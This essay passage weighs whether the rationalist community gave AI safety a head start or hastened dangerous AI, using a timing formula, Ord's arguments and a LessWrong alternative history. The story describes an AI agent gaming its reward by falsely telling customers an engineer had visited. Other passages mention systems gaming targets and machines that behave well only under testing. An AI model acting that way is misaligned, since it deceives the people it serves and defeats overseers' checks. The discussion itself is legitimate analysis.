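(*D* − *S*) − (*D*′ − *S*′) = (*S*′ − *S*) − (*D*′ − *D*)

The field's gain is the number of years by which the community brought the work forward, minus the number by which it brought the danger forward.

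Nobody knows *D*, and Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. The formula only needs the difference between *D*′ and *D*, but the date still affects how much a gain matters. If dangerous systems arrive in 2028, a field that started in 2015 has 13 years to prepare and one that started in 2023 has 5. If they arrive in 2060, the two have 45 and 37 years, and the head start matters much less.

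The year of the first large grants, 2015, is a reasonable choice for *S*. Suppose that without the community, nobody organizes the field until ChatGPT alarms researchers such as Bengio and Hinton, so *S*′ is 2023. If AI develops at the same speed with or without the community, the field gains 8 years.

Now suppose that AI would have arrived two years later without the community. Bengio and Hinton reacted to what AI systems could do, so they would have reacted two years later as well. *S*′ moves to 2025, and the gain is (2025 − 2015) − 2 = 8 years, as before. Subtracting the two years without moving *S*′ would wrongly give 6. If people start work because of a capability shock, any delay in AI postpones the start and the danger equally, so the gain doesn't change.

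Russell complicates this, because he went public in April 2014 without such a shock. If he had done the same without the community, setting *S*′ at 2014 would wrongly compare one professor with a whole field and give a gain of −1. If a single professor is enough to count as serious work, then *S* is also 2014 at the latest and the gain is zero. If it takes a field, Russell would have needed time to find money and colleagues, and he might have built one by, say, 2018.

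| World without the community | *S*′ | *D*′ − *D* | Gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work waits for ChatGPT, which comes on the same date | 2023 | 0 | 8 |
| AI is two years later, but people start work in 2023 anyway | 2023 | 2 | 6 |
| AI is two years later, and work waits for it | 2025 | 2 | 8 |
| Russell builds a field by 2018 | 2018 | 0 | 3 |
| Russell builds a field by 2018, and AI is two years later | 2018 | 2 | 1 |

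(*S* is 2015 throughout.)

The last row is the least favorable to the rationalists. Slower progress in AI wouldn't have delayed Russell much. If somebody like him would have started the field soon anyway, the field lost a year for every year by which the community sped up AI.

An eight-year head start for a tiny field also matters less than it might seem, because a field that starts later can grow faster and catch up. The field grew from about 10 people to about 400 in eight years, which is a little over five doublings, or one every 18 months. If the frightened governments and very rich companies of 2023 could have doubled the field every six months, the same growth would have taken less than three years. That pace may be too optimistic, because newcomers need training, and the early field produced most of the people who could train them.

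### Which early work is worth most

Ord (2014) considered the value of an early start in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, before most of this work existed. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway.

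Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing course, improving an organization and building a person's skills all help more the sooner they happen. Growth may be the most important, because an hour of early recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, with each step finished before the next can start, though Ord was least sure about this point.

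He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If he was right about both, a year of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred years of specific research done then. These are rough guesses, and he belonged to a movement that was actively recruiting, but they fit the record fairly well. MIRI worked hard on a kind of machine that hasn't been built, which is the sort of mistake he had in mind. The 2015 grants drew in established academics, who then trained students.

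Ord also allowed for early research that makes a subject respectable enough to attract other academics, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did in 2016. Even the grants were nearsighted, though. Deep learning was the technology the field would most need to understand, but GiveWell noticed that it was underrepresented among the winning projects, and suspected that small budgets had put off some leading institutions.

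His advice assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, because experts surveyed by Bostrom's institute typically expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. ChatGPT came out eight years later, which he couldn't have foreseen. If dangerous systems arrive by 2030, recruits will have had less time to become useful than he expected, and more of the early effort should have gone into direct research on neural networks.

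### A history without the warnings

In October 2025 a LessWrong writer published an alternative history of AI in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Sam Altman. In this history, Hinton and Russell never worry about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories still develop neural networks, but years later than they actually did, and nobody calls the technology general.

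In this world, the first big language models appear in 2021 as a dull new cloud service. The sellers don't train them on human preferences, because that is expensive and customers can add a list of banned words. Companies use the models to write emails and negotiate prices. In 2025 a telephone company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologizes, and the industry responds with better monitoring screens.

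A year later, some laboratories begin to study why their systems keep gaming their targets, because failures cost money. The engineers in the story therefore discover misalignment as a fault in their products, and nobody thinks of extinction. By then computer chips have become much cheaper, and when companies finally start to build enormous models, progress is very fast. Safety seems urgent only in 2028, when machines already run much of the economy and it is probably too late.

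Contrary to a common assumption, ignoring advanced AI for longer might have left people less time to deal with it between the first alarm and the danger. In the story, *S*′ and *D*′ both fall around 2028, with almost no time between them. The terms in the formula cancel only if that interval stays the same. If cheap hardware shortens it, the rationalists gained the world more than eight years.

The story's author says that none of it is evidence. It also assumes much of what would need to be proved. It removes Russell's and Hinton's worries along with the rationalists, although both men would probably have worried anyway. If Hinton had still quit Google in 2023 to warn the public, the quiet in the story would have ended.

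One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would look much like the real one, at least until 2025. Different people and companies would lead, AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind, and people would talk less about doom and work less on alignment. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, everyone had heard of Deep Blue, and Kurzweil and Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky mostly connected founders with funders, who would otherwise have found somebody similar a little later.

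The author answered that people who say this treat technology as if it had only one path. Solar power languished for decades when there was no excitement or market for it, and companies whose founders cared about safety have behaved very differently from the others. The reader and the author may both be partly right. The reader has the better case about when capable AI would arrive, because several rich companies were working on neural networks for their own reasons. The two hardly disagree about alignment research, where the author's case is stronger.

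### Did the community bring the danger closer?

The most serious charge against the rationalists is that they helped create the companies they now fear. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, and Tallinn invested too. Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog in early 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else", and mentioned DeepMind's funding and the decision to start OpenAI.

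The connections Altman named are real, though he may have been teasing a critic. Some effective altruists think their movement may have brought catastrophic AI a couple of years closer. Others point out that somebody was going to build these companies, and that other founders might have cared only about profit or prestige. Musk, for example, listed AI among the things that would most affect humanity's future when he was in college, about 20 years before Bostrom's book.

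The dispute also covers safety research, which produced the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT pleasant to use. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The reply, apparently Christiano's, was that the training method had made only a modest difference and that OpenAI could have got a similar result by training on examples of good conversations. He added that even $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of a total of $200 to $500 billion, and might have brought AGI forward by a week or two. Allowing for other effects, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

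That estimate comes from someone with a reason to want a low number, and it covers only one product. For the founding of whole companies, six months to two years seems a fair range, though this is very uncertain. Hinton's students built their network in 2012 without help from rationalists, and Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation.

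An acceleration of that size would cancel the whole head start only if someone else would have started the field almost as early. But if the rationalists helped turn AI into a race between a few ambitious companies, they may also have made it harder for anyone to use the preparation time well. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to keep AI out of the hands of a single company, and within a few years several companies were competing, each afraid of falling behind.

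### Better reasoning or worse?

Some admirers, such as evalu, value the rationalists more for the quality of their thinking than for their early start. Others reply that the community mainly attracted people who already reasoned well, or that effective altruists deserve part of the credit. Some members worry that loyalty to Yudkowsky influences the community more than good reasoning does.

The 2015 grants give some support to both sides. GiveWell published its doubts about the decision, including the chance that the research would be useless, and admitted that it had caused a misunderstanding with the institute. Few foundations are so frank about their grants. But the same page shows that friends, housemates and former colleagues assessed one another's proposals. People who live together tend to find the same arguments convincing, and outsiders who might have objected weren't part of the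 group.

Reasoning from first principles helped the rationalists see, long before there was any evidence, that a capable machine might behave well only while people were testing it. It also led them to expect a machine that worked by logical proof and pursued a goal somebody had written down. A field that grew out of ordinary engineering would probably have studied neural networks earlier but deception later.

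Some people on LessWrong now worry that language models might learn to see themselves as machines that deceive and destroy their makers, because the internet text they learn from includes 20 years of essays about such machines. A skeptic answers that any machine capable of wiping people out would work out for itself that someone might unplug it. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it applies more to very capable machines with firm goals than to today's models, which pick up much of their character from what people have written.
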